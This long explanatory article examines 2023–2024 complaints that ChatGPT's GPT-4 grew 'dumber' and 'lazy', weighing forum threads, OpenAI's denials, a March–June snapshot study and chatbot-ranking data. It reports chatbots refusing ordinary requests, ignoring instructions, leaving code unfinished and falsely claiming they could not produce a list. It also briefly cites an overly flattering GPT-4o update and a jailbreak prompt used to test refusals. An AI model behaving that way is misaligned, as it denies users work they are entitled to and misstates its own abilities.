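# Complaints that ChatGPT got "dumber" and "lazy", 2023–2024

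## What users on r/ChatGPT complained about, and what they could not see

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue any text it is given. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, to subscribers who paid about $20 a month. By late May some subscribers were complaining that it had become worse. They posted on Twitter (now X), the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, OpenAI's own developer forum and r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum about the chatbot that OpenAI does not run. OpenAI denied the charge in July 2023. A second wave of complaints, mostly about "laziness", followed the release of a new version that November, and the company acknowledged it in December.

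A June 2023 r/ChatGPT thread titled "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" already contained most of the dispute. One user answered that OpenAI had "dumbed it down to save on costs" and that prompts now needed to be far more explicit to get the same kind of output as before. Another wrote "Oh hey it's this post again", and someone replied "And it won't be the last." The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* quoted the exchange in late November 2023, when the forum was arguing about the same thing again in a thread titled "The New GPT-4 Isn't Lazy, We're Just Using It Wrong". Its author, a programmer, thought the latest version followed instructions exceptionally well but had no direction of its own, so users should store detailed instructions in a custom GPT, a tailored copy of the chatbot that paying users could build. A user called Danskiii had built about six of these, with phrases like "very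 important" in them, and reported that "instructions are still regularly ignored."

### Six claims in one complaint

Posts like these run several accusations together, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Six of them recur, on Reddit and elsewhere.

1. The model lost ability. On Hacker News, behnamoh, in *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, wrote that GPT-4 had become much faster but produced buggier code and shallower analysis, more like a "GPT-3.5++" (GPT-3.5 was the older, free model). The post collected 947 points.
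2. OpenAI secretly cheapened it. Some users took the extra speed as a sign of less computation. Inquirer Technology (2023), in *OpenAI product head denies GPT-4 got "lazier and dumber"*, passed on a more technical version from Sharon Zhou, head of the startup Lamini, who speculated that OpenAI was replacing one large model with a group of smaller specialized ones. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI found this plausible and said that he had no confirmation.
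3. It refuses more and says less. Complaints about censorship and content rules are older than GPT-4: they made up 5.9% of r/ChatGPT posts in January 2023, by the count of Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Later posts added answers that had shrunk to general advice.
4. It ignores instructions. Danskiii's reply is one example, and Fortune (2024) counted dozens of Reddit users who described the chatbot's disobedience as 2023 ended.
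5. It leaves work unfinished. Programmers received code with placeholder comments where the working lines should have been. Semafor reported on 30 November 2023 that the startup founder Matthew Wensing, who posted his screenshots on X, had asked for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples.
6. It gets worse with every update. A long thread on OpenAI's forum has this as its title, *GPT-4 is getting worse and worse every single update*. In March 2024 the complaint was back once more, according to Business Insider's *Uh-oh — it looks like ChatGPT's AI model got lazy again* (2024).

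The claim about cost is partly independent of the others. A company can make a model cheaper to run without making it worse, and can make it worse by accident while trying to improve it. The claim about every update is the hardest of the six to establish because it requires a series of measurements that all show a decline, rather than a single before-and-after comparison.

### How a model can change under its users

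Much of the argument depends on the difference between capability, what a model can do under some suitable prompt, and behavior, what it does in response to the prompt it actually gets. "Dumber" is a claim about capability and "lazier" is a claim about behavior, so a test of one can miss a problem with the other. Wensing seems to have run into a problem with behavior. According to the Daily Dot, he asked ChatGPT for a list of all the weeks up to 5 May 2024, and it answered that it could not produce an exhaustive list. It produced the list once he showed it an example of the format.

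Developers build a model in two stages. The main training run, on a huge amount of text, gives the model most of its capability. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of further training, for instance on sample answers and people's ratings of answers. It shapes how the model responds, including how long its answers are, what it refuses, and how literally it takes instructions. A company can repeat the fine-tuning and release the result under the same name, but it can't fully predict how the new version will behave. In a December 2023 post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI acknowledged that separate training runs can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behavior, even when the data are the same.

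Developers who use the API, which lets their own programs send prompts directly to a model, have some protection against this. They can request a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4-0314 for 14 March 2023. They can also request an alias, such as gpt-4, which OpenAI can switch to a newer snapshot at any time.

*Watch Your Language* (2023), a study of language models as moderators of online comments, shows how much a new snapshot can matter. It tested two snapshots of GPT-3.5, from 1 March and 13 June 2023, on the same prompts and comments. Median recall, the share of rule-breaking comments that the model caught, fell from 0.63 to 0.40. Median precision, the share of comments it flagged that did break the rules, rose from 0.75 to 0.83. F1, the usual combined score, fell from 0.68 to 0.53. A moderator who wanted to catch every violation would call the June snapshot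 dumber, though one who was tired of false alarms might well prefer it.

The ChatGPT app adds layers that an API snapshot does not have. OpenAI puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages and can rewrite it at any time without changing the model. OpenAI also decides how much of a long conversation the model receives. One participant in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT GPT-4 Output got Faster and Worse?* put the app's limit at about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 8,000 or 32,000 in the API. If that was right, a user whose chatbot "forgot" an earlier message may have reached this limit rather than been given a weaker model. Subscribers also could not easily tell which model they had. A contributor to the "every single update" thread pointed out that the version behind ChatGPT Plus did not necessarily have a public name, and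 that OpenAI tested new models on only some users.

ChatGPT could also seem to get worse by chance, because a language model usually picks each next token at random, weighted by probability. The same prompt can get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. Suppose GPT-4 solves some coding task in 80% of attempts and never changes. Of the users who try the task once in April and once in June, 16% (0.8 × 0.2) will see a success followed by a failure. Another 16% will see the reverse, but only the first group has a reason to post a complaint.

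### What changed, and when

Most of the dates below come from the timeline that Dai and colleagues compiled from OpenAI's announcements. DailyAI (2023) dates the second GPT-4 snapshot to June 2023, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* covers the early 2024 update. The May app versions are those that users named on OpenAI's forum.

| Date | Version or change | Where |
|---|---|---|
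| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4; first snapshot gpt-4-0314 | App and API |
| 3, 12 and 24 May 2023 | Dated versions of ChatGPT | App |
| June 2023 | Snapshot gpt-4-0613 | API |
| 20 July 2023 | Custom instructions, which users write once for all their chats | App |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that accepts longer inputs; snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview | API and, soon, app |
| January 2024 | Snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview, more thorough at tasks such as code generation by OpenAI's account | API |
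| April 2024 | Further GPT-4 Turbo update; shorter responses in ChatGPT from 11 April | API and app |

OpenAI's first substantial answer to the complaints came at the end of May 2023 from Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with outside developers for the company. As The Decoder (2023) reported, Kilpatrick wrote on Twitter that the GPT-4 model behind the API had not changed since mid-March, and that differences in its output came from random variation. He said the ChatGPT app was "always changing", but that he used it for hours a day and had noticed no decline. He said there was "nothing specific" to say about the reports.

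Kilpatrick's statement was a clear denial for the API but closer to a concession for the app, which most people on r/ChatGPT were using. He did not say whether the changes involved the model, the system prompt or something else. Chance scatters answers around an average without moving it, so The Decoder's suggestion that chance could also explain the app's fluctuations does not really work.

Comments on OpenAI's forum fit Kilpatrick's division between ChatGPT and the API fairly well. In the "Faster and Worse" thread, one person called the 12 May version of ChatGPT "a major downgrade" from the 3 May version and said the 24 May version was worse still, while another wrote that results through the API were as good as ever. In a separate thread, *GPT has been severely downgraded*, a user whose team ran more than 100 prompts every day saw no big change in the GPT-4 API. That is better evidence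 than almost anything else in these discussions, but it concerns the API, which OpenAI said it had not changed.

### What the threads can show

A forum thread is good evidence that people had a complaint, and it records when they had it and how they described it. It can also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. But it doesn't show what share of users had the problem, because satisfied users rarely start a thread to say that GPT-4 is working as usual. Most posters also compare a new answer with their memory of an old one instead of rerunning the old prompt. One reply to behnamoh's post asked for benchmarks, and another answered that it would be hard to settle the matter unless someone had already been collecting answers.

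A few researchers kept records of ChatGPT's output over time. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded it monthly and daily, and found that later versions were better at detecting offensive language but scored lower on some other tasks. The pattern suggested that OpenAI had introduced new versions around March and June and kept the model stable in April and May. Those dates don't match when the forum users thought the downgrade happened. But benchmarks of language understanding are a poor measure of programming ability, which many of the complaints were about.

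Complaint threads also prompt more complaints. One programmer in the "every single update" thread had at first blamed his own prompts or custom instructions, then found the thread and wrote that it "verifies my suspicion". The thread could not verify it, but it did lead him to add his own complaint.

Dai and colleagues come closest to a proper count. They collected 137,154 posts that appeared on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025 and had a language model label each by topic. About 3.0% reported a recent drop in quality, or some 4,100 posts, nearly four a day for three years. The monthly share reached 3.9% in November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, then fell for a time, and was 5.0% in November 2025. The share of posts about ignored instructions rose from 1.5% in January 2023 to 4.2% at the end of the period. Neither trend was statistically significant after the researchers corrected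 for testing 86 topics at once, so the rises are suggestive at most. The share of posts containing "dumb" or a similar word barely changed, from 1.1% at the start to 1.0% at the end.

These figures make the complaint look persistent but never dominant. By contrast, in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 27.2% of all posts contained at least one of three common complaints about it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which tracks Reddit reactions to model releases, paraphrases posts saying that OpenAI's later models have lost their depth and no longer keep track of context, complaints that could have come from 2023.

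About half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT came from people posting there for the first time, so a few habitual complainers are unlikely to account for the numbers. Still, Reddit's users skew young, male and educated, and Dai and colleagues stress that posts reflect what people find worth posting about. The count also leaves out posts with fewer than two comments, including complaints that nobody answered.

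Complaints may also increase because users become harsher, even when the models stay the same. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, as far as their network addresses can identify them, and harder prompts did not explain the change.

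So a GPT-4 that never changed would probably still have drawn more and more criticism, which makes the number of threads weaker evidence that the model got worse. Rising standards do much less to explain why a user saw a drop between consecutive app versions nine days apart, because standards that rise by a point or two a month would barely change in that time.

### Release notes, then and now

Users could have settled some of this themselves if OpenAI had told them what it changed and when. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions and called the updating process "opaque". The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, and thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off. But Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT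 is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story", and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

OpenAI now discloses much more. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which cover July 2024 to May 2026, record the withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and a rewritten system prompt that made one model more conversational in January 2026. According to a March 2025 entry, developers could use an improved GPT-4o under an alias, with a dated model to follow some weeks later. According to a March 2026 entry, paying users who reach their limit on one model will be switched to a smaller one, the sort of substitution that people on r/ChatGPT had suspected in 2023.

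The notes vary in detail. The November 2024 entry on an update to GPT-4o mini lists the groups of users who received it but does not describe what changed. In August 2024 OpenAI said that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. The notes can also be late. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before it answers, spent on its Standard and Light settings, and by mistake it shortened the Extended setting too. It first mentioned this in the notes on 4 February, the day it restored Extended to its former level. A subscriber who complained before then that Extended was thinking less would have been right, but could not have confirmed it from the notes.

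## OpenAI's July 2023 denial that GPT-4 had been made dumber

*The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber'*, an article by Alistair Barr published in Business Insider on 12 July 2023, gathered complaints from Twitter and OpenAI's forum and connected them with a rumored redesign of GPT-4. One developer said using the model was like driving a Ferrari for a month and then finding it had turned into an old pickup. Barr had asked OpenAI for comment the day before and received no answer.

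On 13 July 2023, Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, wrote on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," adding that "we make each new version smarter than the previous one". His "current hypothesis" was that people who use the model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed before. He asked anyone with an example of a decline to reply and promised that OpenAI would investigate.

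Business Insider reported that several people told Welinder they had sent him examples privately, and one pointed him to Nihit Desai, a startup co-founder who had found GPT-4 worse at labeling data. In another example, GPT-4 gave the correct answer only on the second attempt. Welinder called that a bug, according to The Decoder, but random sampling can also produce a wrong answer followed by a right one.

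This defense differed from the one OpenAI had used in May, when Logan Kilpatrick said that the model behind the API had not changed. On 27 June, OpenAI pointed the gpt-4 alias at the new June snapshot, so by July Welinder was defending a change to the model.

His post claims that OpenAI had not downgraded GPT-4, that each version was smarter than the last, and that heavy users were noticing more faults. Some of these claims could be true and others false, for instance if heavy users were noticing both old faults and new ones.

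### Heavy use and old faults

The hypothesis about heavy users is plausible as a partial explanation. Suppose GPT-4 makes a particular silly mistake in 2% of its answers and never changes. Someone who tries ten prompts in the first week has an 82% chance of not seeing the mistake (0.98 to the power of 10). After 200 prompts, the chance of missing it is below 2%. Regular users also move on to harder tasks, and they probably remember the answers that amazed them in March better than the ordinary ones, so in June they compare a typical answer with an exceptional one. Willison preferred a similar explanation.

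But heavy use would also help people notice a real decline. Christi Kennedy, one of the forum users Barr quoted, argued that people who weren't pushing GPT-4 to do what it used to do wouldn't notice, while those using it fully would see that it was "obviously much dumber". She drew the opposite conclusion to Welinder's from nearly the same observation. Testing which of them was right requires giving the model the same prompts on an earlier and a later date.

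A blogger who writes as Coagulopath did this on a small scale. He had at first dismissed the complaints on Reddit, reasoning that after two and a half months "the new toy shine has gone". Then he realized he still had GPT-4's answers to questions from March, and in June he asked them again. Coagulopath's *Yeah, GPT-4 Got Worse* (2023) goes through six of these prompts. Asked for events in Italian history from years that were multiples of five, GPT-4 listed ten in March, of which he marked seven or eight correct, and thirteen in June, of which he accepted between four and six. Asked how many polygons the 1996 video game Quake could draw per frame, it answered 200 to 400 in March, which was about right. Its June answer was four times as long and never settled on a figure, and another attempt put the number at 50,000. Both versions failed a puzzle about timing an interval with burning ropes,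 but he thought the June attempt was arguably better.

This is better evidence than memory because the prompts were the same and the old answers were on file. Coagulopath also started fresh conversations, asked several times and reported the best June answers he could get, which should have favored the June version. But he graded the answers himself, knowing which version had produced each one. Six prompts are also very few. If the two versions were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, the March version would win at least five out of six about 11% of the time. And he used the ChatGPT app, so even a real difference could have come from a new system prompt instead of a new model. The most informative result may be that several answers had become longer and vaguer, which looks like a change in behavior and doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost any knowledge.

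Coagulopath later changed his mind again. In a follow-up post, "GPT-4 Is Not Getting Worse", he called his tests flawed and biased, according to a summary on the aggregator Best of AI. He disliked GPT-4's tone and thought he might have wanted it to fail. When he ran the prompts again, some answers were better than before and some were worse, and he concluded that GPT-4 might have declined in some areas but not systematically. His experiment is therefore weak evidence against Welinder's hypothesis, but it doesn't do much to support it either, since a test that small could easily miss a moderate decline.

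### Whether each version was smarter

OpenAI soon qualified the claim that every version was an improvement. On 20 July, a week after Welinder's post, it updated *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), its announcement of the June snapshots. OpenAI wrote that its top priority was making new models "smarter across the board". It said that most of its metrics had improved, but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and that its evaluation methods were not perfect.

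Welinder could still be right, because a model can be smarter on average and worse at the one task a particular customer needs. But a customer who had found it worse at that task would have read his post as a flat contradiction of their experience, and the update as an admission that the complaint might be justified. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023) cited the update as OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4's behavior had changed since its release. OpenAI did not publish the metrics. The only specific improvement it named was in function calling, in which the model writes a structured request for another program to carry out, such as a weather lookup.

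In the same update, OpenAI responded to customer feedback by postponing the withdrawal of the March snapshots from 13 September 2023 to 13 June 2024 at the earliest. Demand for the old version is weak evidence that it was better, because developers who have spent months adjusting their prompts to one model have good reason to keep it even if its successor is stronger. Many of the people complaining were ChatGPT subscribers, who could not choose a snapshot.

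It is also unclear what "smarter" would mean for an update of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, point out that the main training run for the largest models takes months and is so expensive that developers never repeat it. The June snapshot was therefore probably the March model with different fine-tuning, and the two probably differed mostly in behavior.

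Chatbot Arena offers an independent test of how people liked that behavior. It avoids the two worst weaknesses of Coagulopath's experiment, because its voters judge unnamed models and cast thousands of votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, converted the votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use. If one model's rating is higher than another's by d points, its expected win rate against the other is

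1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%.

In December 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update rated the two GPT-4 snapshots separately for the first time. The March version scored 1201 points and the June version 1152, a difference that LMSYS called surprising. The 49-point gap gives the older model an expected win rate of about 57%, equivalent to winning 42 of 100 votes, tying 30 and losing 28. The June snapshot was closer to the June version of GPT-3.5, at 1112, than to the March GPT-4. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was small partly because strong and weaker models perform similarly on the everyday prompts that many visitors type, but the ratings are still hardly what one would expect from Welinder's post.

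LMSYS did not claim to know the cause. It had retired the March snapshot when OpenAI switched the alias in late June, so most of the votes on the two versions came from different months, and the visitors, their prompts or the way they voted might have changed. The March version had also never been compared with models added to the site after July. It was also possible that people really did prefer the March version. To find out, LMSYS put it back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well against other models.

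There are two reasons to doubt that a change in voters explains the whole gap. First, GPT-3.5 had a similar update at about the same time, and its June version was rated slightly higher than its March version (1112 versus 1106). Second, although Arena voters became harsher over the following year, a harsh voter judges both answers on the screen harshly, which shouldn't favor either snapshot. A change in the kinds of prompts is harder to rule out, since it could lower GPT-4's rating without lowering GPT-3.5's.

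By late March 2024, with far more votes, the gap had shrunk to 27 points, which gives the March snapshot an expected win rate of about 54%. *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* (Tom's Guide, 2024) lists the March snapshot at 1185, from 33,499 votes, and the June snapshot at 1158, from 51,860. Some of the original difference may well have come from the changed voters and opponents. The remaining gap is too large to be chance, since chance should move a rating by only a few points with this many votes.

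On this evidence, people who compared the two snapshots slightly preferred the earlier one to June's, so "each new version smarter" is wrong if it means that users would like each version better. But if a model loses 54 comparisons out of 100 to its predecessor, most users would struggle to notice, and the difference is far too small to be described as a Ferrari turning into a pickup. Voters rated the later GPT-4 Turbo well above both snapshots, so there was no steady decline. The votes concern models that LMSYS reached through the API, so they don't show what subscribers were getting in the ChatGPT app in May, weeks before the June snapshot came out.

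### The cost-cutting rumor

The remaining accusation is that OpenAI made GPT-4 worse on purpose to save money. The company had a motive, because GPT-4 was slow and expensive to run, ChatGPT subscribers paid a flat monthly fee however long their answers took to compute, and OpenAI said in June that it would soon admit many more developers from the GPT-4 waiting list. Some users also pointed to GPT-4's increased speed. Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, tweeted that its output was faster but worse.

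Speed is poor evidence of a smaller model, however, because a provider can make a model faster by adding hardware or by writing more efficient software to run it. In the June announcement, OpenAI did say it was making its systems more efficient, but it used this to explain price cuts for GPT-3.5 and for a model that turns text into numerical representations. It did not cut the price of GPT-4.

Alleged leaks about GPT-4's design also supported the rumor. In the week of Welinder's post, the startup founder Yam Peleg wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts" with 16 experts. The hacker George Hotz had earlier described an eight-way mixture on a podcast. Such a model contains sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input, which saves computation. In Sharon Zhou's theory, each of the smaller models would have specialized in a subject such as biology or physics.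 According to Barr, OpenAI researchers had described a less drastic design in 2022, with one network that has many sets of weights and a mechanism that selects among them.

The leaks described GPT-4's design, but even if accurate, they didn't show that it had changed between March and June. GPT-4 could have been a mixture of experts from the day it was released, in which case the design wouldn't explain a later decline. Oren Etzioni called his own evidence for a loss of quality anecdotal, and nobody in Barr's article produced a document or measurement showing that OpenAI had swapped the model. Outsiders couldn't rule out a swap either. As VentureBeat noted, OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method when it released the model.

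A service can also get worse without a deliberate downgrade, as two confirmed faults from 2025 show. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, ChatGPT was supposed to route each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before answering. The automatic switch failed for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Weeks later, the AI company Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models to three bugs in the systems that run them. In the worst hour, one of these bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand but conceded, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that its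 evaluations had failed to pick up what users were reporting. OpenAI could likewise have missed a fault in 2023 and made its denial in good faith, though nobody has shown that there was one.

A more recent case falls between a bug and a downgrade. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, because users were waiting too long for answers. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which it considered acceptable for the gain in speed, but it reversed the decision in April after complaints. The company nevertheless wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that it never intentionally degrades its models. It had changed a setting in the product, not the models. Welinder's denial was about GPT-4, so it would also be compatible with a change of that kind in ChatGPT.

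## The Chen, Zaharia and Zou study of GPT-4 in March and June 2023

On 18 July 2023, five days after Welinder's denial, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley posted the first version of their comparison of the March and June models. In its most striking result, GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. Many people who thought GPT-4 had become worse took this as proof.

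Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to a low 0.1. They used the API and did not test the ChatGPT app.

The first version of the study had four tasks: prime numbers, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. By October 2023 there were eight. The Harvard Data Science Review published the study in 2024. The researchers said they wanted to show that GPT-4's performance on simple tasks could change substantially, not to assess the model as a whole.

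### The prime-number test

All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Without doing any arithmetic, a model could score 100% by always outputting "prime" or 0% by always outputting "composite" (not prime). The revised version added 500 composites, which the researchers drew at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June.

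A score near 50% is what a model gets by ignoring the number. Suppose it answers "composite" with probability c, whatever the number is. It will be right about a share c of the composites and 1 − c of the primes, so its expected accuracy is

½c + ½(1 − c) = ½.

June GPT-4 was close to c = 1. The paper's confusion matrix, which compares the model's answers with the correct ones, implies that it called 499 of the 500 composites and 488 of the 500 primes composite. It got the other 12 primes right, which is the 2.4% in the first version, and 511 of all 1,000 numbers right, which is the 51.1%. The two June scores therefore describe the same behavior.

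The prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The March snapshot of GPT-4 did so, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June snapshot skipped the steps and gave only its answer, in an average of 4 characters. Without the request for steps, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap came from the June snapshot skipping the steps.

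### Could March GPT-4 recognize primes?

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that the study's first version had measured a change in behavior but presented it as a loss of ability. They tested the models on their own set of 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" and that each was guessing according to its fine-tuning. They cited a March answer in which GPT-4 listed the primes that might divide 19,997 and then, without testing any, said that none did.

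The 84% accuracy in the revised version seems to contradict this, because a guesser should get 50%. If March GPT-4 still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites. Yet it missed nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

This is probably because the two sides used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any product with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take a shortcut such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 (906 out of 16,907) have no prime factor below 30, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that checked the last digit and called everything else prime would therefore be right about all the primes and two thirds of the composites in the revised test, for an overall accuracy of about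 84%.

| | 500 primes (first version) | 500 primes and 500 composites (revision) | Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "prime" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always say "composite" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Check only the last digit, otherwise say "prime" | 100% | about 84% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | near 0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | near 100% |

This match doesn't prove that March GPT-4 worked that way, but the answers printed in the paper are consistent with it. The model rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. It also wrongly gave a remainder for 4,323 divided by 3 (4,323 = 3 × 1,441). Chen and colleagues inspected eight March answers by hand, found the logic mostly sound and counted seven correct conclusions. A last-digit check would get six or seven out of eight right on average.

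So the March version of GPT-4 did better than guessing on ordinary composite numbers, but it probably couldn't test a difficult number for primality. If so, GPT-4 lost much less ability in the update than the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% suggests.

The second math task is harder to dismiss. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The researchers asked 500 questions about how many happy numbers a short interval contained, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The most common correct answer was 1, which was right about a third of the time, so March GPT-4 can't have reached 83.6% by always giving the same answer. June GPT-4 gave the answer 1 about three quarters of the time and was barely more accurate than if it had always done so.

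On this task too, June GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March snapshot scored 27.0% and the June snapshot 32.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the models were only guessing clearly doesn't extend to this task, which was not in the version they criticized. Their claim about capability still stands, since another wording might have led June GPT-4 to work through the numbers. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of a loss of capability, and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

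They had also conceded in their original critique that this is little comfort to someone whose prompt has stopped working. A user who asked for careful reasoning and got a four-character answer had a legitimate complaint, even if a better prompt existed.

### Better code that no longer ran

The programming test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site that runs submitted code against its own tests. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's unedited answers in March and 10% in June.

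The main reason was formatting. June GPT-4 put marks before and after its code that are not valid Python, though a chat window would probably use them to display the code neatly. When Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, the March score stayed at 52%, or 26 problems, and the June score rose to 70%, or 35 problems. With only 50 problems, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in fifteen, so this is weak evidence of improvement, though still strong evidence against a collapse in programming ability.

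Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the first version penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful, and the new scoring largely supports their complaint. But the prompt did ask for only the code. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have seen it break, while someone copying code from the ChatGPT app might have noticed only that the answers were slightly better.

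This test has little bearing on the complaint about unfinished code. LeetCode's easy problems need only a few lines, and GPT-4's answers were about 20% longer in June than in March.

### The other tasks

The remaining results went in both directions.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a "jailbreak" prompt | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
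| Opinion-poll questions | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-hop questions, which combine several facts | Matched the right answer exactly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Visual puzzles | Matched the right answer exactly | 24.6% | 27.2% |

The sensitive questions were 100 requests the models were not supposed to answer, such as one to explain why women are inferior. Answering fewer of them meant a model was safer, and June GPT-4 was also better at resisting a jailbreak prompt, which tried to get around its restrictions by having it play an amoral chatbot. This test can't show whether GPT-4 was refusing more harmless requests, which is what annoyed users. It does confirm that refusals had become curt, since March GPT-4 typically explained its objection in a paragraph, while June GPT-4 apologized and said it couldn't help.

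The opinion questions are closer to the complaint about refusals, because they came from ordinary public polls. One question was whether the United States would be more or less important in 30 years. GPT-4's answer in March was "less". Its answer in June was that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. Some people would prefer the June answer, but anyone using GPT-4 to fill in surveys could no longer get answers to most questions.

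The largest improvement, on the multi-hop questions, is as doubtful as the fall in the programming test. To answer these questions, GPT-4 searched Wikipedia through LangChain, a popular programming toolkit that required each reply in a fixed format. The March snapshot often failed to follow the format. In one case it correctly worked out that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain returned an error because it could not parse the reply. The June snapshot may have scored higher largely because it followed the format better.

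On the medical exam, 12.2% of the answers changed, although the score fell by only about four points. The June snapshot must have corrected some mistakes while making new ones. A doctor who tried a few questions in March and repeated them in June could easily have found one that GPT-4 now got wrong.

### Did GPT-4 stop following instructions?

Chen and colleagues suspected that many of these changes happened because GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions. They tested this with simple instructions that required little knowledge. One prompt asked whether a paragraph contained numbers and told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's score on this prompt fell from 99.5% to 0.5%.

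March GPT-4 wrote "[yes]" and June GPT-4 wrote "[Yes]". The scoring evidently required a lowercase letter, which the prompt had used but not explicitly demanded. Most people would say that both versions had followed the instruction, so the 99-point drop is almost no evidence of how well GPT-4 followed instructions, though the change would have broken a program that looked for the exact text "[yes]".

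The other instructions produced better evidence. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when answering sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It followed restrictions on wording, such as describing machine learning using only words that end in "n", for 11 of 20 prompts (55%) in March and 2 (10%) in June. Although 20 prompts is a small sample, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. GPT-4 was about as good in June as in March at adding a comma after each word or at capitalizing every letter, but its accuracy at doing both together fell by 9.2 percentage points.

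These results support users who said that GPT-4 had begun to ignore what they asked for, at least for some kinds of instruction. They don't establish a general decline, and in the LangChain test it was the March version of GPT-4, not the June version, that disregarded the required format.

### How people read the paper

According to Scientific American, several headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and other reports stated that it was. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opened with "It wasn't your imagination". It correctly explained that some results had improved and that the study didn't evaluate overall performance, but it wrongly said that the researchers had prompted the models through ChatGPT. That mistake made the study look like a direct test of the product people were complaining about.

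Narayanan and Kapoor thought the paper provoked a strong reaction because many enthusiasts had already believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 had declined. Some regarded OpenAI's denial as gaslighting and had also seen the rumor that the company was saving on computation. The paper seemed to vindicate them on both points.

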